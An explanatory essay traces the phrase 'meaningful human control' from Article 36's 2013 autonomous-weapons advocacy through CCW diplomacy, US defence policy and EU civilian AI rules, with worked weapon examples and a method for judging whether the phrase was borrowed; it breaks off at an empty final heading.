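# Meaningful Human Control: From Autonomous Weapons Diplomacy to Civilian AI Governance

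## Autonomous weapons, automated decisions and how to tell whether a phrase was borrowed

"Meaningful human control" refers to the role people must keep in a machine's actions for those actions to be acceptable. The British disarmament group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, in an argument about weapons. Philosophers, European ethics bodies, lawmakers and diplomats have since applied it, or similar wording, to self-driving cars, welfare decisions, workplace software and advanced AI in general. Some took it from the weapons debate, while others may have arrived at similar wording without knowing of that debate. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of both weapons diplomacy and civilian AI governance, and a rule about what counts as evidence of borrowing.

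### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense has had a definition of autonomous weapon systems since 2012. The current version of its policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines one as a weapon that, after someone has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. The 2012 version said "a human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had removed only the word "human". The change makes little difference, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

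Diplomats in Geneva work on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under a UN arms treaty, the CCW. The Group's chair keeps a "rolling text", a draft that changes from session to session. The late 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses a slightly longer formula, covering weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The Group had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the word should be dropped again, because people and machines share the work of identifying a target and their parts can't be cleanly separated.

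Sari's example is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which is roughly a missile that can wait in the air. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles and searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, Harpy breaks off. People have already judged that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and fixed how close a match must be, but nobody has chosen the particular radar that Harpy attacks.

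Despite all that preparation, Harpy is still an autonomous weapon under the December 2025 draft, because a weapon remains autonomous when a person sets the parameters of its target. The Pentagon draws the line in much the same place. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. Harpy's crew select a type of target, so Harpy is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition too.

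A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, although the two are easy to confuse because neither has anyone on board. The drone's pilot may be a continent away but still watches the camera feed, chooses the target and fires, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target itself. The same drone can operate either way. It is an autonomous weapon when it runs software that finds and attacks targets unaided. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who report that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

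### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses something, chooses an action and carries it out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the first major report on the subject by a campaigning group, classified robotic weapons by the human's role in that cycle. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command, as with remotely piloted drones. With a human *on* the loop, it can act on its own while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out* of the loop, it selects targets and delivers force without any human input.

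A person can occupy one of the positions these categories describe while doing little in it. Human Rights Watch recognized this immediately and counted as "fully autonomous" any weapon whose supervisor has so little scope to intervene that the supervision is nominal. For example, an operator with half a second to veto each of forty engagements is formally "on the loop" but has little chance to intervene.

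European writers on civilian AI adopted the same vocabulary and added the term "human-in-command". *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web page that reproduces the wording of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, defines it alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. A person in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social and economic effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. The guidelines use "in the loop" in a sense close to the military one, meaning that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the drafters thought was often neither possible nor desirable. Their "on the loop" is looser than the military term. It means that a person intervenes while engineers design the system and monitors it once it runs, but it doesn't mention the power to override a single action, which defined the category in the weapons debate.

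### The law of war and the treaty on conventional weapons

International humanitarian law governs how parties may fight once a war is under way. Its rule of *distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take *precautions*, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics with a view to sparing civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum to treaty delegates, argues that these rules call for human judgement, because a soldier may have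 to read a stranger's tone of voice or bearing to know whether that person is a threat.

Autonomous weapons also change when these duties can be carried out. Sari, in the Lieber Institute article, splits verification into four tasks: gathering information about a possible target, assessing how reliable that information is, characterising the target in law, and confirming that what is about to be struck is the target so characterised. An attacker who picks a target in advance can finish all four before firing, but Harpy's crew cannot, because at launch there is no particular radar to confirm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in this branch of law, holds that the attack begins at activation and that users must be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. It therefore wants strict limits on target types, area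 and duration. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target before there is one. Sari also argues that if machines may never perform any part of a legal assessment, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

The ICRC's limits seem to weaken this objection somewhat. A commander could vouch in advance for nearly every radar that Harpy might hit during one hour over empty sea, but no commander could do so for a week over a city. The ICRC would rule out the city launch, whereas Sari would ask whether the system's own checks were good enough, or whether it could break off the attack when they were not.

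States have discussed such weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols regulating weapons that its full title describes as "excessively injurious" or having "indiscriminate effects". Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* reports that 117 parties agreed in November 2013 to hold a first meeting of experts the following May. Two more informal meetings followed, and in 2016 the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group is open to all parties, other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups. Campaigners and officials have therefore attended the same meetings for years, which matters when asking who carried the phrase elsewhere.

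The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The rule also applies to drafting. At the opening of the Group's final session of 2026, the chair read out its mandate to "further consider and formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Not every forum requires consensus. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Three weeks later, the CCW's parties could agree only to continue elaborating a text whose legal form they left open. A phrase may therefore be missing from an agreed CCW text because a single government refused it, even if a hundred others wanted it.

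### The civilian rules

Automated decisions about people raise a similar worry in a milder setting. If a program scores a claim for housing benefit and an official then clicks "approve" or "reject", it may be unclear which of them decided. European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An official's involvement can take a decision outside this rule, so lawyers have had to ask how much involvement is enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, uses the broader notion of human oversight. It defines this as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary (EDPS, 2025).

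Ethics guidelines are not binding, but they supply wording that legislators later use. The most important ones here came out on 8 April 2019. An independent expert group set up by the European Commission produced them, according to *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019). The EU's AI Act is law. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on its first amendments in May 2026, as Global Policy Watch reported. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises a provision that requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in operation. International statements beyond Europe include summit declarations, recommendations from UN agencies, and principles that governments endorse and no court enforces. Their drafters can use more sweeping language than legislators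 can, because no company has to show an inspector that it has complied.

### Three grades of evidence

"Human", "control" and "meaningful" are ordinary words, so two committees can combine them without either having read the other's work. The available evidence that a phrase was borrowed from the weapons debate comes in three grades.

The best evidence of borrowing is a **named source**, a citation in which a civilian text credits the phrase to the weapons debate or a work from it. This establishes that the writers knew the debate and drew on it, but not that the phrase kept its meaning, since they could cite a definition written for firing at a target and apply it where nothing is targeted or fired. A citation also identifies only the immediate source. The EDPS, for example, credits its definition of oversight to a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, which is not a weapons text. Anyone who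 suspects a military origin would have to look for it in what Sterz and colleagues had read.

**Shared people or institutions** are weaker evidence. Someone who spoke at the weapons talks may later join a panel on civilian AI, or one organisation may publish in both fields. Such a link shows that the phrase could have passed from one field to the other, but not that it did. If the dates are in the right order and the wording matches exactly, borrowing may well be the most likely explanation. Even then, a panel has many members, and the one with a background in disarmament may have spent the meetings on something else. Minutes, successive drafts or a participant's account could provide the missing evidence.

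The weakest grade is **look-alike wording** with no other evidence of borrowing. The memorandum by Human Rights Watch shows that the language of control is old and widespread. A Hague convention of 1907 allowed unanchored sea mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". In 1986 the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had "effective control" of rebel operations in Nicaragua. A lawyer who writes "control" into an AI rule may be thinking of cases like that rather than of weapons. "Rubber stamp" can mislead in the same way. Human Rights Watch quoted a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who wrote in 2012 that oversight of lethal robots would be useless if the operator merely rubber-stamped each engagement. Critics of automated decisions use the same image for officials who approve whatever the computer recommends.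 The shared image is weak evidence of borrowing, because it comes from office life and Thurnher used it a year before Article 36 coined "meaningful human control".

Two texts can also resemble each other without either having copied the other. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012 (Stop Killer Robots, *Losing Humanity report*), and the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive two days later. They classified autonomous weapons in nearly the same way but used different names, so Human Rights Watch (2013) had to match their terms. Its "human-on-the-loop weapon" was the Pentagon's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". Neither could have copied the other's published text in two days. They may have drawn on the same older sources, or the problem may simply lend itself to that classification. Conversely, "on the loop" referred to different powers in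 2012 and in the EU guidelines of 2019, even though the wording was the same.

A matching phrase is stronger evidence of borrowing when it would be unlikely to appear otherwise. "Human oversight" would probably appear in an AI law even if its drafters knew nothing about autonomous weapons such as Harpy, so its presence is almost no evidence of borrowing. The exact words "meaningful human control" in a text written after 2013 are harder to explain as coincidence. They justify looking for a citation or a shared author, but the case stays in the lowest grade until someone finds one.

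Legislators and diplomats rarely cite sources, so a missing citation is poor evidence of whether they borrowed a phrase or arrived at it independently. Showing independence calls for positive evidence, such as a date before 2013 or a different source that the drafters name.

### Dates, 2012 to November 2026

- **19 November 2012:** Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic publish *Losing Humanity*.
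- **21 November 2012:** The US Department of Defense issues its directive on autonomy in weapon systems.
- **2013:** Article 36 coins "meaningful human control"; in April, campaigners launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.
- **May 2014:** CCW states hold their first meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons.
- **2016:** The CCW's Fifth Review Conference sets up the Group of Governmental Experts.
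- **8 April 2019:** The European Commission's expert group publishes its ethics guidelines for AI.
- **25 January 2023:** The US Department of Defense reissues its directive.
- **2023:** CCW states instruct the Group to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus.
- **June 2024:** The EU adopts the AI Act.
- **29 October 2026:** 163 countries vote for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.
- **21 November 2026:** The CCW's Seventh Review Conference gives the Group a mandate for 2027 and 2028, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

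## What "meaningful human control" meant in 2013

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's own doctrine was less firm. A 2011 note described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and said this would be lawful if the controlling system could properly assess the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to this mismatch. It argued that the minister's promise offered little assurance until the government explained what "human control" meant, and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

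Laura Boillot (2013) posted the paper on Article 36's website on 19 April. The group presented it to the press four days later, when it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, repeated the demand, which he said did not "seem a lot to ask", in the press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

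The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) credits Article 36 with the phrase "meaningful human control" but lists earlier uses of "human control". Experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in Berlin in 2010 had warned of "the loss of human control", and the Pentagon had used the words in its 2012 directive. Members of Article 36's staff belonged to that committee, so they very probably knew the older wording. They added the word "meaningful" and specified what humans should control.

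The April paper set three requirements and described the list as incomplete. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why the system has proposed a particular object as a target. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Setting some parameters for the mission is not enough, since nobody expects even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without them. Article 36 told the press that it is also not enough to order the deployment of a system that then selects its own targets.

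That November, Article 36 took the phrase to Geneva in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for CCW delegates that asked states to say what such control consists of. An endnote limits the subject to weapons and excludes "civilian applications of this technology". Article 36 repeated the exclusion in its memorandum of May 2014. Anyone who later applied the phrase to cars or welfare decisions was therefore extending it beyond the scope Article 36 had chosen.

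### The phrase, word by word

Critics focused on the word "meaningful" because it is vague. In Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), Moyes replied that they had missed the point, because the word marks a minimum of control below which an attack is unacceptable and leaves states to negotiate where that minimum lies. "Appropriate", "sufficient" or "necessary" would also have left the minimum undefined. Moyes still preferred "meaningful", partly because "appropriate" suggests a standard that shifts with the context, and partly because "meaningful" suggests something that matters to people rather than an administrative step.

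The vagueness was also tactical. Heather Roff, a scholar of international relations who began working with Moyes in 2014, recalled in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024) that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states negotiating a ban. UNIDIR offered a more principled defence, that humanitarian law already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". The comparison is limited because lawyers have had more than a century to give that term some content, while "meaningful human control" was new in 2013.

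The phrase includes "human" because the law of war is addressed to people. Moyes argued that a weapon that strikes a certain heat pattern is running a process, not applying a legal rule. A commander has to foresee the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful. This argument applies even to a perfectly accurate weapon, because the treaty places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the weapon is not one of them.

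Article 36 never used "control" to mean absolute control, since nobody knows exactly what any weapon will do once it is in use. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes control as the means by which a person's judgement reaches the machine. The group kept the word because someone could judge a situation perfectly and still have no way of making the weapon act accordingly, while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

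The most legally significant part of the phrase is "over individual attacks". In humanitarian law, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, and a commander must weigh distinction, proportionality and precautions for each one. A single attack can include several strikes. Moyes gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are close together in an area that the commander knows, one decision can reasonably cover them all. If they are spread over a much wider area, the commander knows less about what surrounds each vehicle. At some point, which the law doesn't define, a single judgement no longer covers them all.

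Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would steadily broaden what counts as a single attack. If sending a machine over a province for a week counts as one attack, a commander can follow every rule about attacks while making almost no specific judgements. Requiring human control over each attack is meant to keep attacks narrowly defined, but the requirement itself depends on what "attack" means. A government could accept it, read "attack" broadly and change nothing. Article 36 partly conceded this in its May 2014 memorandum, which said that states would have to discuss the boundaries of an individual attack.

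Other users soon changed the object of the phrase or dropped it. In November 2013 Human Rights Watch told the CCW that there should be meaningful human control "over targeting and kill decisions", and by 2014 UNIDIR found people using the phrase without saying what humans should control. UNIDIR warned that people might then mean control over the weapon, over some of its functions or over each attack without noticing that they disagreed. The shorter phrase is also much easier to borrow for civilian settings, such as a welfare office, because it doesn't mention attacks.

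### The premises and elements of 2016

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, funded the next stage of work. In January 2015 it called for research into keeping AI safe. According to Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*, the institute's research priorities already included meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for the programme. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) reported on the awards on 1 July. The institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that the first round awarded $7 million to 37 teams, with the Open Philanthropy Project as a second funder.

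Roff, then at the University of Denver, was to receive $136,918. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* says the project would produce a conceptual framework for control of autonomous weapons and a public dataset of semi-autonomous ones, and that Article 36 would pass the results to diplomats. *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016) reported that she had compiled data on 284 weapon systems by September 2016. The grant is evidence that the weapons debate and AI-safety research shared an institution, and it shows that people who funded AI-safety research knew the weapons phrase by 2015. It doesn't show that they took their own ideas about controlling AI from that phrase, and the project they funded was about weapons.

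Roff and Moyes (2016) presented the framework in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing for CCW delegates. The briefing begins with two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Some control is therefore necessary, and having a person present does not guarantee it, but how much is enough remains open. The first premise is an observation about opinion, and Roff and Moyes do not argue for it at length. They had little need to in Geneva, because no state was likely to defend a weapon that moved freely and killed people without reporting back.

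Roff and Moyes then set out what gives people control over technology in general. The technology should be predictable, meaning that it behaves as expected within known limits. It should be reliable, and its failures should not be catastrophic. It should be transparent enough for its ordinary users, rather than an ideal user in a laboratory, to find out what it is doing and why. Those users also need accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and the setting it will operate in. A person has to start the process while that information is still current, and there must be a way to intervene in time. Identifiable people and the organisations that produced the system must be accountable for what happens.

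"In time" can mean anything from "picoseconds to hours or days". No human can step in within a picosecond, so Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to do it. This is a large concession, because an automatic cut-out can then count towards human control. None of the list's general elements mentions weapons, which is also odd for a paper about them. Someone designing a car or a benefits program could adopt the list almost unchanged, despite what the 2013 endnote had ruled out.

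### Before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes divide control in war into three periods. Before hostilities (*ante bellum*), engineers, buyers and trainers largely determine how predictable a weapon will be and what guidance its users will have. Here the paper cites a 2007 work by Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher who later helped extend meaningful human control to cars, so ideas passed in both directions between weapons policy and the ethics of civilian technology.

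During hostilities (*in bello*), a commander weighs what the weapon will probably do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted harm. Armed forces distinguish the tactical level of individual engagements from the operational level of a campaign and the strategic level of the war. Roff and Moyes require control at the tactical level, and orders from a higher headquarters can't replace it. Under their requirement, a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a human order and a fresh legal judgement.

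Afterwards (*post bellum*), someone has to be answerable. Under existing law, commanders answer for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates only if they had "effective control" over them. A weapon that nobody effectively controls might therefore leave a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly take the blame for a harm. For the near term, Roff suggested treating advanced weapons like the marine mammals that navies train to find mines. A handler who fails to train or look after the animal properly is guilty of dereliction of duty.

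### Four weapons put to the test

The elements are matters of degree. Article 36 noted in 2017 that they also interact, so a system with a broad description of its targets may need to operate in a smaller area and for less time.

The easiest case is an operator who presses a button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This operator meets the 2013 requirement of a positive action, and a court could perhaps even hold them accountable, but they lack meaningful control because they know nothing about the target. The same button press could count as meaningful control if the operator had a current picture of the target area, the reason for the computer's recommendation and enough time to refuse.

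UNIDIR points out that a predictable action can have an unpredictable outcome. An anti-personnel landmine is about as predictable as a machine can be, because it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. But the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it or whether the war will still be going on, and usually can't call it off. An ordinary mine with no time limit therefore gives the soldier too little information and too little ability to intervene for meaningful control. A mine that disarms itself after a short period in a closed area allows more control, and the CCW's rules limit how long remotely delivered anti-personnel mines can stay active. If laying the mine counts as the attack, the soldier's legal judgement at that moment has to hold for as long as the mine is live.

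Warships carry automatic guns such as Phalanx to shoot down incoming missiles. A British minister told the House of Commons in June 2013 that someone always sets the parameters when defensive systems run in automatic mode, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). By Article 36's standard that argument fails, because it would apply to any weapon. The April paper reports a better argument, that the crew understand what the sensors respond to and decide where and for how long the gun runs by itself. That looks like meaningful control when the gun runs for a few minutes under missile attack in open water, but much less so if the crew leave it in automatic mode for days near a civilian air route.

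The loitering munition is the hardest of the four cases. Suppose a crew sends Harpy, the radar-hunting weapon, over a wide area for several hours. The technology may be reliable, a person has launched it and a commander is accountable, but the commander's information goes out of date during the flight. An enemy could move a mobile radar next to a hospital. Moyes argues that in equally complex surroundings a larger area and a longer time always mean less control, though a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. By that reasoning, the commander lacks meaningful control over this launch but might have it over a one-hour flight above empty sea.

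Elsewhere in the same paper, Moyes takes a stricter view, writing that the law implies a machine can't identify and attack a military objective unless a person has judged an attack on that specific objective at that time. Harpy can't meet that test, however small the area. The strict reading would also rule out sensor-fuzed munitions, which are fired at an area chosen by a commander and then strike the first object that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of an engine. Moyes denied that existing law straightforwardly sets such narrow limits, so he probably intended the graded reading. That reading can be used to judge each use of a weapon but seldom the weapon itself, which makes it an awkward basis for a ban.

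Paul Scharre, an analyst whom UNIDIR cites, objected in 2014 that large numbers of uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control raised at that year's CCW meeting, which might mean that the standards were at fault. Article 36 responded by questioning the accepted weapons too. In a 2014 memorandum, it observed that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match the heat signature of a military vehicle, and that neither manufacturers nor governments had published what testing they had done. It also cited Brimstone, a British missile that can search for tanks by itself. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, so Brimstone needed additional mechanisms for human oversight. Being in service evidently didn't prove that a weapon gave its users enough control in every war.

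### Who has control when many people share the work?

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, tested the premise about pressing "fire" against a routine mission by a crewed aircraft. Her post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), describes an F-16 pilot flying through cloud and heavy rain at night to bomb a military compound. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot has its coordinates and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, but will probably never see the target. When the aircraft comes within range, the bomb's computer suggests the best moment for release and the pilot presses the switch.

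This looks uncomfortably like a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, concludes that people have been looking for control in the wrong place, because the military spreads it across many people and stages. The paper describes NATO's six-phase cycle, which begins with the commander's objectives and moves on to developing targets and choosing weapons for them. Selecting a target takes several phases and may be well advanced before anyone has thought about a weapon. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already argued that a state following similar steps could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations. The American research organisation CNA (2018) advised the CCW that human control would be most effective over the whole process.

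Roff and Moyes have a partial reply. Their premise concerns a person without awareness, whereas the pilot has had a briefing, and they accept that different people may contribute to control at different points. But they insist on control at the tactical level, and Ekelhof's officers approved the compound at the operational level. If "tactical" refers to the rank of the person who decides, the F-16 mission fails their test, which seems wrong. The mission passes if the word refers to how specific the decision is, because somebody judged a strike on this compound. This second reading fits Moyes's worry about ever-broader attacks and accommodates most of what Ekelhof says. Harpy's long flight still fails under it, because nobody at any stage has judged a strike on the radar that it finds.

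Roff moved closer to Ekelhof's position in the 2024 essay, which says that meaningful human control consists of processes and rules that people create, and was never a demand for physical control over a weapon. From the sling to the nuclear missile, people have used weapons they could not steer after release. This is fair to the 2013 paper, which required a person to start each attack but not to guide the weapon to its target. But Roff also describes an aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, chooses a munition, fires it and returns, and says this could be "completely permissible" under the concept. Article 36 had told the press in 2013 that ordering a deployment and leaving the machine to pick its targets was not meaningful control. The two positions are compatible only if the rules governing Roff's aircraft ensure that a person has judged that particular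 attack.

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, wanted firmer limits. Their *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) derives three roles for the human controller from the main objections to autonomous weapons. The controller must stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, be someone a court can hold responsible, and, as a moral agent, make the decisions that affect people's lives. A person should therefore choose each target by default, with or without suggestions from a program, though states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and settings.

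Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach gives clearer answers than the 2016 elements. A defensive system that only shoots down shells and rockets could select its own targets while a person supervised it with a veto. Loitering would be a reason for stricter control, so a person would have to choose Harpy's target radar. They also reject a Dutch proposal that commanders could exercise sufficient control while planning a mission, because conditions may change after launch. They hoped the exceptions would make a treaty easier for military powers to accept. But states would have to agree on each exception, which the CCW's consensus rule makes difficult.

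## How states argued over control and judgement in Geneva

The main rival to "meaningful human control" is a slightly older phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment. The 2023 version kept this wording, and American diplomats have defended it in Geneva. States there disagree over whether it is enough for a person to judge an attack well, or whether that person must also be able to control the weapon.

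### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American officials say this is deliberate, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and the task. They also argue that an operator who can steer every part of a weapon but approves each strike by reflex has plenty of control and exercises hardly any judgement. Roff and Moyes used nearly the same case in 2016 to argue for meaningful human control, so both camps agree that reflexive approval is worthless.

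The conditions attached to the formula require the armed services to test a weapon in realistic settings. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request new instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Anyone who orders or operates one must act "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war.

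A weapon could meet all of these conditions and still fail Article 36's test. Take again a radar hunter like Harpy, and suppose that engineers tested it thoroughly and senior officials approved it, but that it has no radio link, so nobody can recall it. The commander studied good intelligence about the district, judged the risk to civilians to be low and limited the flight to six hours. In the fourth hour, the enemy moves a mobile radar next to a hospital, and the munition dives on the radar.

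The design allowed the commander to exercise judgement, the munition stayed within its limits and the commander took care. On Article 36's account, the commander still lacked meaningful human control, because no one had judged a strike on that radar and no one could have stopped it. An American lawyer might answer that six hours was too long for that district, so the level of judgement was not "appropriate". Any state that uses the formula could argue either way, because the directive lets the armed force using the weapon decide what level is appropriate.

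### From the expert meetings to the guiding principles

The 2013 phrase "meaningful human control" had some early support. The chair's report on the first expert meeting, in May 2014, recorded that some delegations found it useful and that others thought it needed more work. Two years later, the experts' recommendations to the treaty's review conference referred to "appropriate human involvement" in lethal force. This wording used the American adjective, "appropriate", but included neither of the disputed nouns, "control" and "judgement".

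In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the treaty's parties endorsed that November. Under one, people must keep "human responsibility" for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Under another, "human-machine interaction" should ensure lawful use, and its extent should depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The word "control" appears in the principles only in "command and control", the military term for the system through which commanders direct their forces.

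Every state could accept "responsibility" because it establishes who answers for an attack without specifying what that person must be able to know or do beforehand. A soldier who buries a landmine may be fully responsible for it years after losing all control over it. The principles therefore ruled out the argument that the machine is to blame, but left the minimum level of control as unsettled as it had been in 2013.

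Judgement came somewhat closer to consensus than control did. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* describes an earlier list of points on which the Group might have found consensus. One point would have required states to ensure that an operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context", including through constraints on the weapon. Those constraints are a form of control, although the wording makes them a way of exercising judgement.

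### How the rolling text joined the two words

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026 and wrote the rolling text. His July 2024 version treated control and judgement separately. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces one sentence stating that "control with regard to weapon systems is needed" for compliance with international law, without specifying whose control, and another stating that human judgement is "essential" to lawful use.

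Later drafts combined "control" and "judgement". Digital Watch reports that the November 2024 version would have barred systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By December 2025, the draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS had reversed the order, stating that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". In both versions, "human" applies to both nouns.

"Context-appropriate" was a concession to states that feared a single fixed standard, but it left open how indirect the control could be. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked in May 2025 whether humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a system selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system starts selecting targets.

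Many governments thought the text was already good enough to negotiate from. Brazil said so on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 a year later. But the Group worked by consensus, so even a large majority in favour of the text could not prevent changes to its wording.

### Why the order of the words mattered

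When the final session opened on 31 August 2026, the draft report said that "human judgment and control" were needed. In den Bosch then proposed "control and human judgment" instead, and delegates spent much of 1 September debating the change. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that afternoon, shows that they disagreed about substance as well as style.

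Part of the dispute was about grammar. In "human judgment and control", "human" describes both nouns, but in "control and human judgment" it describes only "judgment", so a reader may conclude that a machine can control itself. Pakistan's delegate objected to the second wording for this reason, arguing that the text could only mean human control, since people set the area, the duration and the kinds of target, and keep the power to switch a weapon off.

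The United Kingdom supported the new order for nearly the same reason that Pakistan opposed it. Its delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that armed forces use, and that a state governs both its people and its equipment. An automatic cut-off is a control in this sense, even though no person operates it at the time. Roff and Moyes had conceded in 2016 that an automatic process could intervene where people are too slow. The British view is coherent, but it needs a further rule that a person must have chosen the cut-off and understood what it would do. The second sentence of the draft partly met this need by saying that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly". Greece had preferred the old order but accepted the new one because of that sentence.

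Israel objected to pairing the two terms because, its delegate said, "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggests that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel wanted the text to allow for judgement exercised through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Norway answered that the draft already said it did not imply constant direct control. It would have preferred to explain the phrase rather than reverse its word order, and called the old order "already a major concession". Belgium explained that this was a concession because many delegations, including its own, had begun by asking for meaningful human control.

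The two sides hardly disagreed about whether judgement or control comes first in practice. Pakistan said, as did African states in a joint statement, that judgement precedes control and informs it. Japan agreed, yet supported naming control first. China preferred the old order, which named judgement first, but described judgement as embedded in people's control over weapons rather than preceding it. Sri Lanka wanted judgement named first because recognising a surrender or weighing civilian harm takes human reasoning, and because criminal liability depends on what a person knew and intended.

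### Judgement without the means to act on it

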